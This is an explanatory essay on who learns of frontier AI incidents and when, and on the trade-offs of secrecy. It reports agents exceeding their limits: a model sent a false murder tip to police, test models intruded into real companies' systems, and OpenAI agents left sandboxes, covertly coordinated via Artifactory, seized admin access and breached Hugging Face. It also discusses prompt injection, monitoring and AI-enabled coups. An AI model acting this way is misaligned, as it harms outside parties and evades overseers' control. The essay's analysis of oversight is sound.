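# Who Is Told During a Sudden Frontier AI Incident: Secrecy and Oversight Under Time Pressure

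## Incidents, recipients, and the difference between informing and consulting

A frontier developer, or laboratory, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a company sometimes discovers that one of its systems can do something dangerous, has been misused, or has acted outside its instructions. A handful of employees usually know first, and they have to decide whom else to tell, in what order and how soon, often before they understand what happened. Laws and voluntary rules govern parts of that decision, and people disagree about how small the informed group should stay while the danger lasts.

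In October 2026 Anthropic, the laboratory that makes the Claude models, told the US State Department that a model under test had sent incomplete visa applications through the department's public website. A department spokesman put the number at 20. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that a practice copy of a government form had failed to load, so the model found and submitted the real one. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were intact. Few people would call this a disaster, but Anthropic still had to decide whether to tell the department and the White House, whether to publish, and whom to name. It told both and published a report, but left out the names of the outside organisations at the request of some of them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted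 Fake Tip To Police*.

### Misuse, capability findings and control incidents

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes, enables or nearly causes serious harm, or crosses a limit that its operator set. The most familiar kind is misuse, in which a person asks a model for help with a fraud or a break-in and the model gives it. The system did what its user wanted, so the fault lies with the user and with the safeguards that let the request through. Anthropic said in a September 2026 report on malicious use of its models that it had blocked each of the activities it found and had passed information to government authorities and industry partners (Associated Press, 2026).

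A capability finding is the discovery, usually in testing, that a model can do something dangerous, before any harm has occurred. For example, The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) recounts that Anthropic warned of its Mythos model's hacking abilities and held the model back from wide release. Because no harm has occurred, there is no victim to notify and no date of harm from which to count a notification deadline. The developer does have to make a decision about release, and there is usually time to consult an outsider first.

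In a control incident, an agent (a model that carries out long tasks with tools such as a web browser) does something significant that nobody told it to do. Official guidance was slow to cover incidents that start with the AI system itself. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is responsible for US civilian cyber defence, once ran an exercise with more than 50 AI experts that treated the AI system as something to defend. SecurityWeek reported that it dealt with incidents that put at risk the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems it enables, or of the information on them. By May 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a set of slides from the US standards agency NIST, included AI as victim or target but also as deceiver, working for an attacker or for a defender. MeriTalk reports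 that NIST is now considering a two-part revision of its main incident guidance, with one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

### What the US agencies count as a control incident

On 16 October 2026 NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents. They write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI, because an executive order tells them to, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The National Law Review gives their definition of an "SI control incident". It has four parts, and all of them have to hold:

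- one or more agents take significant actions;
- the actions are uninstructed;
- the actions compromise policies, controls or security measures, whether explicit or implicit;
- the operator had imposed those measures to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight.

The agencies count an action as uninstructed only if neither the agent's operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. Suppose an attacker hides a command in a web page telling an agent to email a confidential file to a stranger, a trick known as prompt injection, and the agent reads the page and sends the file. The agencies treat this action as instructed, even though the operator never wanted it. They do the same when someone has planted a backdoor in the model beforehand. Their reason is that they want to know whether the agent itself departed from its mandate, and here it obeyed an order from the wrong person.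 The fix is also different, since prompt injection calls for defending the agent against hostile text, while an agent that went astray unprompted would need changes to its training or confinement.

The same reasoning separates a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into somebody's server, but a control incident need not be a cybersecurity incident. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions, messages to outsiders and use of physical machinery. An event can also count as a control incident without harming anyone outside the laboratory.

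TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the co-founder of a security company, calls the exclusion of prompt injection a blind spot. This is fair from the point of view of the affected organisation, which suffers the same theft whoever instructed the agent. But a break-in by a hijacked agent is still a cybersecurity incident, with whatever duties apply to those. Timing is a harder problem, because on the day staff discover a strange action, they may not know whether a hidden instruction caused it. If a duty to notify depended on the classification, the notice would have to wait for the investigation.

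People can also disagree in good faith about what counts as "significant" or "implicit". In July 2026 another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent a made-up witness account of an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic as explaining that it had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. The model therefore broke no explicit rule about forms, though it arguably broke an implicit rule against lying to the police. A spam filter caught the tip. Anthropic put the event among those with "minimal real-world impact", while the police said the city took it very seriously. A company applying the definition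 to itself could decide that this event meets it or that it doesn't.

The agencies define a near-miss separately, as an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An example would be a firewall blocking an agent's attempt to reach the open internet, which outsiders would never see. Hoefer argues for collecting such events because many near-misses together can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, while an accident shows what failed once.

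### Who might hear of it

The possible recipients stand at different distances from the records of what happened. Roughly from nearest to farthest:

1. Laboratory staff, who can stop the system and save the evidence.
2. The laboratory's executives and board, who can halt a whole programme and decide who else hears.
3. The affected party, for instance the owner of a server that an agent entered, who can close the hole and search its own logs.
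4. Technical responders, such as outside security teams, evaluators, or the maker of the software that the agent exploited.
5. Executive agencies, which can investigate, warn other likely targets and in some cases give orders.
6. Legislators, who can demand answers, hold hearings and change the law.
7. Other governments, which can protect their own systems and citizens but mostly have no authority over the laboratory.
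8. The public, including customers, journalists and independent researchers.

The informed group is everyone on this list who knows about the incident at a given moment. Greater distance does not necessarily mean less need. For example, the owner of the server may have more use for the news in the first hour than the board does. News can also travel inwards, as it did in June 2026 when the US government told Anthropic of a way around a safeguard in its model Fable 5.

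Telling one organisation can also considerably increase the number of people who know, because the laboratory no longer controls where the news goes next. After Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip, the police took the matter up with the city's Law Department, its technology office and the mayor's executive team, according to Fox 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website*.

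### The ladder of involvement

To inform people is to tell them of an event or a decision without giving them a say in it. To consult them is to ask for their view while the decision can still change. These are two rungs or so on a longer ladder:

| Rung | What the decider does | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | Tells the recipient nothing | Nothing, unless it notices by itself |
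| Informed afterwards | Tells the recipient once the thing is done | Repair, investigate, protest, seek a penalty |
| Informed beforehand | Announces a decision it has made but not yet carried out | Prepare, and use any powers it already holds |
| Consulted | Asks for a view while the decision is open | Supply missing facts, persuade, put an objection on record |
| Consent required | May not proceed without a yes | Refuse, delay, set conditions |

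A company consults someone, rather than just giving them advance notice, if their objection could change what it does. If a company will release a model at nine o'clock whatever anyone says, a briefing at eight only informs. Some formal channels also inform without consulting. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body, and information sharing as a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Both may be very useful, but neither by itself gives the recipient a say in what the laboratory does next.

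Nobody can give advance notice of an action that nobody intended, so in a control incident the upper rungs apply only to the later decisions about whether to shut the system down, when to restart it, and what to publish. These decisions leave very different amounts of time for consultation. According to MeriTalk, participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. The October practices accordingly include automatic shutdown of the affected agents, which leaves no time to consult anyone. For restarting, the agencies advise operators to start or resume work only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. This amounts to a consent requirement inside the company. The company could also consult an outsider at that point without slowing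 the emergency response.

A laboratory does not always decide alone whether to inform a recipient, consult it or seek its consent. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump asked companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of cybersecurity testing before release, according to The Standard's *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of American tech*. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval before releasing the model on 9 June, according to one person close to the company cited by The Straits Times. If no law made that approval necessary, this was consultation, even if the government's answer carried great weight. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of the model and required a licence for any export or transfer to a foreign national, so the company now needed the government's consent.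 Export-control specialists doubted that he had the authority, since customers use such models remotely and companies generally do not export them, and the administration lifted the ban later that month. A small firm whose server an agent has entered has no such powers, so the laboratory decides how much say it gets.

### Four clocks and a sum

"How long did they take to tell us?" has several answers, because several clocks are running. One starts at the event. Another starts at detection, when somebody first notices that something is wrong. A third starts at attribution, when investigators establish which model acted, whose system it touched and whether anyone had instructed it. The last readings are the moments of notice, and there is one for each recipient. For any given recipient the notice lag is then a sum:

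*notice lag from the event = time to detect + time to understand + time to decide to tell*

The first two terms are the same for everyone the laboratory tells after its investigation. The third varies by recipient, and it is the only one that involves secrecy itself.

The model sent the Philadelphia tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police were told on 7 October. The public was told on 9 October, 83 days after the tip. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Detection took 72 of the 81 days before they were told, almost nine-tenths of the delay, and understanding the incident and deciding what to do took the other nine. Telling the police within an hour of discovery would have shortened the delay by at most nine days.

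Slow detection explains long delays in other cases too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how a review of old test transcripts turned up three intrusions into real organisations. The earliest dated from April, and none of the three organisations had noticed anything, according to Reporter.gr's *Η Anthropic ομολόγησε ότι τα AI μοντέλα της παραβίασαν τα συστήματα άλλων*. They had gone uninformed without anyone deciding to withhold the information. The review missed a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with the outside evaluator METR, and then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

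The total delay matters because an affected party may delete its own evidence before it learns of the incident. According to the TechRadar piece, organisations typically keep certain access logs for 90 days. If a party with that policy is told after 81 days, it has nine days left to find and save its record of the event. If it is told after 91 days, those logs are gone and it has to rely on the laboratory's account.

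Now take a law that requires a laboratory to notify an agency within 15 days of discovering an incident. All the numbers here are invented:

| Date | What happens | Days since the event | Days since discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | An agent enters an outside company's server | 0 | – |
| 29 June | A routine scan of old transcripts flags the run | 120 | 0 |
| 9 July | Engineers establish which model acted and whose server it was | 130 | 10 |
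| 12 July | Executives decide to notify, and the agency hears the same day | 133 | 13 |

The laboratory met the legal deadline with two days to spare, but the agency learned of the break-in more than four months after it happened. If legislators cut the limit from 15 days to three, and the laboratory complied by telling the agency before the engineers had finished, the agency would hear on day 123 instead of day 133. If the laboratory had scanned its transcripts often enough to catch the run within 30 days, the agency would have heard by day 43, even under the 15-day limit. And if "discovery" means the day the company establishes the facts (9 July in the table), the laboratory already meets the three-day limit, so the reform would not make it report any sooner.

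There is still a decent argument for starting the clock at discovery. Nobody can report what they don't know, and a deadline that ran from the event would discourage searching, because a laboratory that found an old incident would immediately be in breach. But a discovery clock doesn't require a company to look for incidents, so one that never looks can stay in compliance. A legislature that cares about the whole lag would therefore need a second rule setting how often and how thoroughly a laboratory must search its own records. It could also shorten the lag by allowing a rough first warning, since the three terms add up in full only if the laboratory finishes understanding the incident before it tells anyone. A company could write "Our model may have been in your system in March" on the day of detection, at the risk of having to retract it.

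## What keeping few people informed protects, and what it costs

A laboratory that has found an incident and understood it may still have good reasons to withhold the news. The standard arguments for government secrecy, collected in *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010), are that it keeps useful information from enemies, lets officials talk frankly, protects privacy, and can be inexpensive to run. Most of these arguments also apply to laboratories, but each justifies withholding the news from only some of the possible recipients, and nearly all of the arguments stop applying after a time.

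### Reasons for silence, and when they expire

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a server through a flaw in widely used software. Until most users have installed a repair, anyone who learns the details can use the flaw too. This is probably the best reason for secrecy, and it still applies when the maker first publishes the repair, because the repair shows attackers where to look. It never justifies keeping the news from the maker or the server's owner, since they are the people who can fix the problem. If criminals are already using the flaw, secrecy mostly keeps defenders from learning about it.

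A second worry is that a rival government will learn what a model can do, then try to steal it or copy the method. This reason for secrecy lasts until the rival has the capability or hears of it some other way, and nobody can predict when that will be. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who wanted nearly all government business done in public, thought that every secret eventually reaches a point where publicity does no more harm. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (Sagar, 2007) points out that he made an exception for defence and foreign relations, where he saw hardly any limit. Secrets about capabilities are close to that exception, so somebody has to review them at intervals. A developer can often disclose that a capability exists but withhold the means of achieving it, as Anthropic did with its warning about Mythos. Such a warning tells adversaries that the capability is possible,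 which is of some use to them, but it also alerts defenders.

Another reason for secrecy is the fear that the public or the markets will react badly. Pozen imagines the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention finding a new virus in one part of the country. Its officials don't yet know how severe the virus is or how it spreads, and even a vague announcement might cause panic, so they say nothing for a while. A laboratory might reason the same way about an agent whose behaviour it cannot yet explain. Silence seems acceptable while the laboratory has no useful advice to give, which might be a few days. After that, it is hard to distinguish from a wish to avoid embarrassment. Pozen objects that the officials are also deciding for everyone that preventing panic matters more than letting people take precautions. In markets, the informed few could also trade on what they know while everyone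 else pays the wrong price.

Investigators also keep quiet so that a suspect won't delete files. If the suspect is an employee or an outside attacker, this makes sense until investigators have copied the logs, which should take hours or days. In a control incident there may be no human suspect, although an agent that can still read the company's messages presumably shouldn't be able to read about the investigation into it. Silence can also lead to lost evidence, because an affected company that hasn't been told about the incident will keep deleting its old access logs.

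The slowness of deliberation is a fair objection to consulting people, but not a good reason to avoid informing them, since a message to forty people takes about as long to send as a message to four. The objection is also much weaker once someone has switched the agents off. A related argument is that people speak more freely in private. Pozen accepts this but thinks it requires very little secrecy. The justices of the US Supreme Court discuss cases in private, and they seem to deliberate perfectly well even though everyone knows the meetings take place.

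Victims' names are the exception, because the reason for withholding them doesn't expire on a schedule. Victims can agree to be named, however, and a laboratory can publish everything else in the meantime.

### What silence costs

The most obvious drawback is that mistakes go uncorrected. Outsiders can't contribute to a decision they don't know about, and Pozen adds that the secret-keepers never learn what the outsiders knew. Suppose a laboratory concludes that its agent only read files on an outside server. The server's owner, if told, might see from its own records within minutes that the agent also created an account there.

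The people at fault may also control the account of what happened. Sagar opens with a 1957 newspaper cartoon by Herbert Block in which two officials who have botched a job wonder whether to stamp the file secret or top secret. He argues that only those who hold a secret can calculate the harm of disclosing it, so asking them to justify their silence is like asking a suspect to supply the evidence. A laboratory is in much the same position. It designed the safeguard that failed, it owns the transcripts, and it will suffer if the account is damaging. This matters even if everyone is honest. A team that set up a test wrongly may sincerely describe the event as a set-up error, while an outsider would ask why the model carried on after signs that it had left the test.

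Secrecy also leaves victims unable to protect themselves. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele observed that no amount of vigilance helps someone who has no idea that there is a secret. The three organisations did not notice when Anthropic's models entered their systems, so they had no reason to change a password or search a log.

Finally, secrecy gives those inside power over those outside. Sagar describes how officials defend a contested policy by appealing to evidence that they cannot show. In 2006, for example, the US Attorney General, Alberto Gonzales, defended eavesdropping without warrants by saying that it had been extremely helpful against terrorist attacks but that he could not give examples because the programme was classified. A laboratory could defend restarting a model in the same way. Blog of the APA (2026) objects on democratic grounds that people cannot hold officials to account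 for things they don't know about, and that secrecy leaves them out of decisions that bind them. This objection applies most directly to governments, but it also applies to a laboratory and an agency that privately settle what to do about a dangerous model, because they are making something like public policy.

### Leaks against errors: an illustrative calculation

Suppose that each person who knows a secret leaks it with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among *n* people is then

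*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

With an invented leak rate of 0.5% per person, the numbers are:

| People who know | Chance of at least one leak | Added by telling one more person |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4% | 0.48 percentage points |
| 40 | 18% | 0.41 percentage points |
| 500 | 92% | 0.04 percentage points |

This is the arithmetic behind the instinct to keep the group small, but it only counts one side. The other side is that an extra person may notice a mistake. Let *q* be the chance that this person catches an error that everyone else would miss, *E* the cost of that error, and *L* the cost of a leak. Telling the person is worthwhile if

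*q × E > p × L*

Suppose a leak would cost $50 million because it would expose an unrepaired flaw, and an uncaught error would cost $10 million. If each additional person has a 0.5% chance of leaking, telling one more person has an expected cost of $250,000, so that person needs at least a 2.5% chance of catching the error. The laboratory should tell the engineer who built the logging system, who has a 10% chance, but not a communications officer with a 0.1% chance. If the cost of a leak falls to $1 million once users install the repair, the threshold drops to 0.05%, and the laboratory should tell the communications officer too. The right size of the informed group changes when a reason for secrecy expires, so the laboratory needs to update its list of names during the incident.

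The right-hand side of the rule slightly overstates the danger in large groups. Once 500 people know, the secret has probably leaked already, so telling one more person adds almost no risk. A laboratory that has told its whole staff therefore has little to gain by withholding the news from a single victim.

This is a rough model, and it fails in several ways. Leak rates differ between a trained security officer and someone who joined last week. The risk also depends on how long the secret must be kept. If each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking per week, eight people keeping a secret for five weeks run the same risk as forty people keeping it for one, so a quick decision with many people may be as safe as a slow one with few.

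People's judgements aren't independent either. Ten engineers from one team may all miss a problem that a single lawyer would notice. Pozen illustrates this with a hypothetical CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister, where telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers, whose main job is to enforce the law, might change the result more than telling many more intelligence officers.

Motive also matters, and can reverse the formula's result. Pozen suggests that very closely held secrets may be more likely to leak, because a person who objects has nobody inside to appeal to. He thinks this may explain why Thomas Tamm, the Justice Department lawyer, called *The New York Times* about a surveillance programme under President George W. Bush. Victims also have a claim to be told because they need to act, whether or not they could catch anyone's error. The formula has no term for that need.

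The most serious problem with the rule is deciding whose losses to count. A leak hurts the laboratory, while an uncorrected error may mostly hurt other people. A laboratory that counts only its own losses can therefore apply the rule perfectly and still tell far too few people.

### Secrets whose existence is public

"Democratic Secrecy" (1999), by the political theorist Dennis Thompson, describes a conflict within democracy. Citizens need publicity to hold officials to account, but some of the policies they want would fail if carried out in public. Thompson's answer is to let officials keep some information secret but make the decision to keep it secret public. Americans know, for example, that their government uses undercover agents and classifies the agents' names, so they can debate whether it should and vote accordingly without knowing the names. Sagar quotes an earlier test from Thompson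 and Amy Gutmann, under which officials may hide the details of a policy but not the policy itself or the fact that its details are secret. Citizens must also be able to judge the policy in advance and review the details afterwards.

For AI incidents, this would mean publishing the rules for withholding information. A laboratory could announce that it will withhold the details of an unrepaired flaw for at most a stated number of days, tell the affected owner at once, and publish a report at the end. People could then dispute the time limit without knowing of any particular flaw.

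The White House's testing of frontier models falls short of this. According to an opinion column in Semafor, the White House discussed a framework for judging the models' cybersecurity risks with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not plan to publish the details. The columnist objects that the United States does not use secret methods to approve medicines or test car safety, but partly defends the arrangement because there is not much of a framework to hide yet and early knowledge of hacking capabilities could be strategically valuable. That is a decent reason to hide test results, but a much weaker reason to hide who decides and by what standard, which Thompson would want made public.

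Pozen develops the same thought into a distinction between deep and shallow secrets. A secret is shallow if people know that someone is withholding something and can roughly guess what. It is deep if a small group of similar officials hides its very existence, so that nobody outside can ask about it or influence what they do with it. Most secrets fall somewhere between, and Pozen places them by four measures:

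- how many people know of the secret;
- what sorts of people know;
- how much they know;
- when they learn of it, and especially whether they can still affect the decision.

By these measures, a break-in is a deeper secret when thirty engineers in one company know about it than when five engineers, a regulator, the victim and an outside auditor do, although more people know in the first case. Pozen argues that deeper secrecy worsens nearly all of secrecy's drawbacks and adds little to most of its benefits. Frank discussion and privacy, for instance, need only shallow secrecy.

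Pozen allows exceptions. Thompson had already conceded that some policies would fail if they were announced even in general terms, and Pozen gives an assassination plot as one example. An AI equivalent might be a flaw so easy to find that saying "there is a problem with this product" would lead attackers to it. Whether a secret counts as deep also depends on how it is described. It is well known that laboratories test whether their models can hack, so in one sense no hacking result is a deep secret. But few people would have guessed that such tests had entered the servers of real companies. Pozen has the same difficulty with the atomic bomb, because people could have guessed that there was a weapons programme but not that it was nuclear.

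Shallow secrecy doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Condon, a law professor, points to shallow secrets that conceal illegal or possibly illegal government conduct. A public rule that lets laboratories withhold "security-sensitive details" could easily create such secrets.

### Whether outsiders can police secrecy

Thompson's solution requires someone to check that officials follow the public rule. Sagar doubts that anyone outside can do it, and he goes through three candidates.

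Transparency laws require officials to disclose whatever is safe to disclose. But officials have to judge what is safe, and they can claim that even giving their reasons would do harm. Sagar gives the example of the US intelligence budget. For half a century, officials mostly answered requests for even the most general figures by saying that publishing them would reveal sources and methods.

The next candidate is a court or a legislative committee that examines the secret on everyone's behalf. But the executive controls what these overseers see. Most members of the Senate's intelligence committee learned of the warrantless eavesdropping from the news. Judges usually defer to the executive because they feel unqualified to predict the harm of disclosure. *Secrets and Leaks* (Sagar 2013), the book that followed the article, still places lawmakers' and judges' lack of information and limited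 ability to assess harm at the centre of the problem. The article also makes an argument that would hold even if governments fixed both weaknesses. A secret committee cannot let its members go public on their own, so a majority has to decide. A majority from the president's party may cover for him, and one from the other party may abuse what it knows. Citizens can't see which is happening.

That leaves review after the event, once secrecy is no longer needed. The executive usually decides when that is, too, and by then records may be gone. During the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, officials destroyed incriminating documents.

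Sagar concludes that democracies in practice depend on leaks, which he calls circumvention. He is uncomfortable with this because oversight then depends on the private virtues of whoever leaks. According to the CIA's review of his book, *Secrets and Leaks*, he finds whistleblowers and the press better than the courts or Congress at discovering questionable intelligence activities. Posner, in *Rahul Sagars Secret Leaks Reviewed by Eric Posner*, also doubts that legal changes would solve the problem. People blamed the rules for restraining spies too much after the September 2001 attacks, and too little after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. Posner expects little from further changes until someone explains how a government can act in secret without compromising democracy.

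If Sagar is right, the leak formula needs another correction. A leak that exposes wrongdoing harms the secret-keeper but benefits nearly everyone else, so *L* can be positive for the laboratory and negative for the public.

Still, Sagar shows only that citizens can never be sure that secret overseers are doing their job. He grants that the overseers may sometimes succeed unseen, and there is some evidence for this from the laboratories. Anthropic found the fourth intrusion while preparing transcripts for METR, so the prospect of outside review led to a correction before METR had read anything.

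### Emergencies: deciding beforehand or trusting the executive

Elaine Scarry argues in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011) that all this still applies in an emergency, when many people would drop it. She says leaders use claims of emergency to persuade people to stop thinking and hand over the decision, but the best emergency responses come from thinking that people did earlier. In cardiopulmonary resuscitation, one of her examples, a bystander can act within seconds because others worked out the steps in advance and the bystander practised them. Her main concern is nuclear weapons, which allow a single leader to kill millions of people without anyone's consent.

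Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend nearly the opposite view in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argue that in an emergency, judges and legislators should defer to the executive, which has the best information and is the only branch that can act quickly and secretly. The other branches, in their view, would be slower and no more likely to be right. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they add that elections and public opinion still restrain a modern president substantially, even though legal limits do little.

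Posner and Vermeule rely on voters to restrain presidents, but voters can only punish what they hear about, so greater secrecy weakens that restraint. Their argument is also weaker for companies, since nobody elected the head of a laboratory. On the other hand, Scarry's example of cardiac arrest is a favourable case for procedures written in advance, because hearts tend to stop in similar ways, but it is unlikely that anyone had written a procedure for a model that sends the police a false tip about a murder.

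The two sides disagree more about what to do than about whom to tell. It is hard to decide in advance how to stop an unfamiliar kind of failure, so there is a good case for letting whoever is on duty improvise. But a laboratory can adopt a rule such as "tell the owner of any system an agent has entered" without predicting how the agent will get in. It could give its incident commander complete discretion over the shutdown and still require them to notify those owners.

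Mokrosinska, in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, argues that showing executive secrecy to be necessary does not make it legitimate. A post on the Blog of the APA says that a government which breaks its normal limits in an emergency must be able to point to principles that permit this. One could reply that a state must survive to protect anyone's rights, but that leaves open who may judge secrecy necessary and how long they may keep making that judgment.

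### AI-enabled coups as an argument for telling more people

In most of the cases so far, the danger is that a small informed group will make a mistake or hide one. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a worse danger, that a few people, or even one, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. Even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, some of whom may refuse to cooperate. AI systems could replace them. These systems might be openly loyal to a leader or secretly loyal to whoever controlled their training. Alternatively, a few people might have exclusive access to systems that plan, persuade and hack far better than anyone else's.

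Exclusive access bears most directly on who gets told. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and had not released it when Davidson and colleagues published in April 2025. A few months may not matter much at an ordinary pace of progress. But Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI systems fully take over AI research, better software alone would yield as much progress as three recent years did. A four-month lead would then be like having ChatGPT when everyone else had GPT-2. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, adds that catastrophic risks could arise during training or internal use, before any release, and that the technical teams would know first.

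Davidson and colleagues therefore want laboratories to share what they know about their models' capabilities, including those of models used only internally, and about who is using the models and for what. Where laboratories cannot publish this safely, they should still give it to a significant number of employees, officials in the executive, legislators from all the major parties, and expert bodies such as independent auditors. The variety of people informed matters more than their number, much as in Pozen's second measure. If an engineer discovers that a model covertly favours the company's chief executive, the usual first step of reporting it up the line would inform the person who most needs watching.

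One objection is that the whole scenario depends on AI far beyond what existed when Davidson and colleagues wrote, as they acknowledge. They also make no claim about how many leaders would attempt it, and the 40% is one researcher's estimate. Wider access to dangerous capabilities also helps terrorists and foreign states, so Davidson and colleagues would restrict military capabilities to several government bodies and give hacking capabilities first to people who defend critical systems. Telling legislators about a capability is much safer than giving them access to it, since they can know that a model designs weapons without being able to use it.

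Telling legislators that a company is far ahead may also achieve little if they have no power to inspect or stop it, which is why Davidson and colleagues want to distribute authority as well as information. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* suggests, without fully endorsing the idea, that leaders who fear a coup might use the threat as an excuse to put their own allies in charge of the laboratories. Requiring that the people informed include members of opposing parties would partly address this risk.

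Telling more people also makes a leak more likely. At the invented rate of 0.5% per person, going from eight people in one company to forty across several institutions raises the chance of a leak from 4% to 18%. Those extra 14 points may well be too much risk if the notice contains a working method of attack. If it covers only the capability's existence and who controls it, the added risk seems small next to the benefit of making sure that no single group is alone in knowing.

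## How a laboratory decides whom to tell

Someone inside a laboratory has to notice an incident, think it important and pass it on before anyone outside can hear of it. Staff make much of the decision about whom to tell at this stage, and an engineer on call may decide more than the chief executive. The fullest account of how this can go wrong comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In July 2026 its agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

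### From the first alert to the board

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company maintains to meet Californian and European rules, describes how it intends to handle incidents. OpenAI can learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, grade its severity and notify the "appropriate internal teams". Response teams contain the incident and establish its cause, scope and impact. OpenAI also considers whether the law requires it to report the incident, or whether any other outreach is "advisable", and uses the investigation to inform any report it makes.

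Outsiders can alert the company to an incident at the beginning, but the company mainly informs people outside it towards the end. Anyone involved in between can stop the news from getting out, usually without intending to. A responder can grade the event too low, or a lawyer can conclude that no statute applies and take the matter no further. The incident procedure gives the board no role and doesn't name the person who judges what is advisable.

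OpenAI's technical report on the break-in describes how word of earlier warning signs failed to reach key leaders. The agents were working in sandboxes, computers isolated so that a model can't affect anything else. In late May an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory, a service meant only to supply software packages, as a message board for talking to other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test and recognised the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded Artifactory, responders discovered an administrator-level takeover of the service and repaired it. Even then, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know that the message board existed or understand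 why it mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July, and four days later agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

The leaders did not know a fact that their own on-call staff had established eight days earlier. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone hid it. More likely, the odd behaviour looked like part of the exercise, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack.

OpenAI told JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, about the flaw on 6 July, a day after finding the takeover. Security teams have long reported software flaws to the makers, so nobody had to work out whether JFrog should know. No similar practice existed for reporting that agents had started cooperating without permission. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that responding to it may take several specialist teams.

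Executives became involved after another alert on 19 July. Within a day, staff had connected the alert to the break-in that Hugging Face had already announced, and teams across the company began reporting regularly to the executives. Outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike also joined. By then, about eight weeks had passed since the first sighting. OpenAI said in its first public statement that it would take its review to the board's Safety and Security Committee and an internal Safety Advisory Group once the review was complete. Individual directors may well have heard sooner, but a committee that waits for a finished review can't influence whether or when the company tells the victim.

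Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the technical report's concession that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a companion post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI wrote that they "should" have. It also estimated that its software for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but that software was not running on these tests.

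OpenAI has since tied the monitors to automatic alerts. If responders to one of the most severe alerts cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this rule, the on-call staff would need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. The change should help a good deal with containment if the monitor grades the alert correctly. It helps less with disclosure, since a responder can pause a test without telling anyone outside the team. OpenAI says it is also clarifying who may decide to stop a run, approve a restart, or coordinate notices to affected parties "where appropriate".

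### What the companies have promised in writing

OpenAI's other main document, the *Preparedness Framework*, covers much larger dangers. Its April 2025 version counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The newer governance framework uses a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. The break-in at Hugging Face probably fell short of both, so OpenAI's broader incident response plan matters more for events of this kind. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that stronger safeguards became more urgent because of the incident and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might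 be dangerously good at hacking.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Anthropic commits itself to publishing Risk Reports, which assess how dangerous its models are and whether the benefits justify continuing. The verbs in the two companies' documents show how firm each promise is:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
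| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer "will make the ultimate determination" | Company leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group |
| The board | The two officers "will promptly share" their decision, and need the board's approval in one special case | A board committee oversees safety practices |
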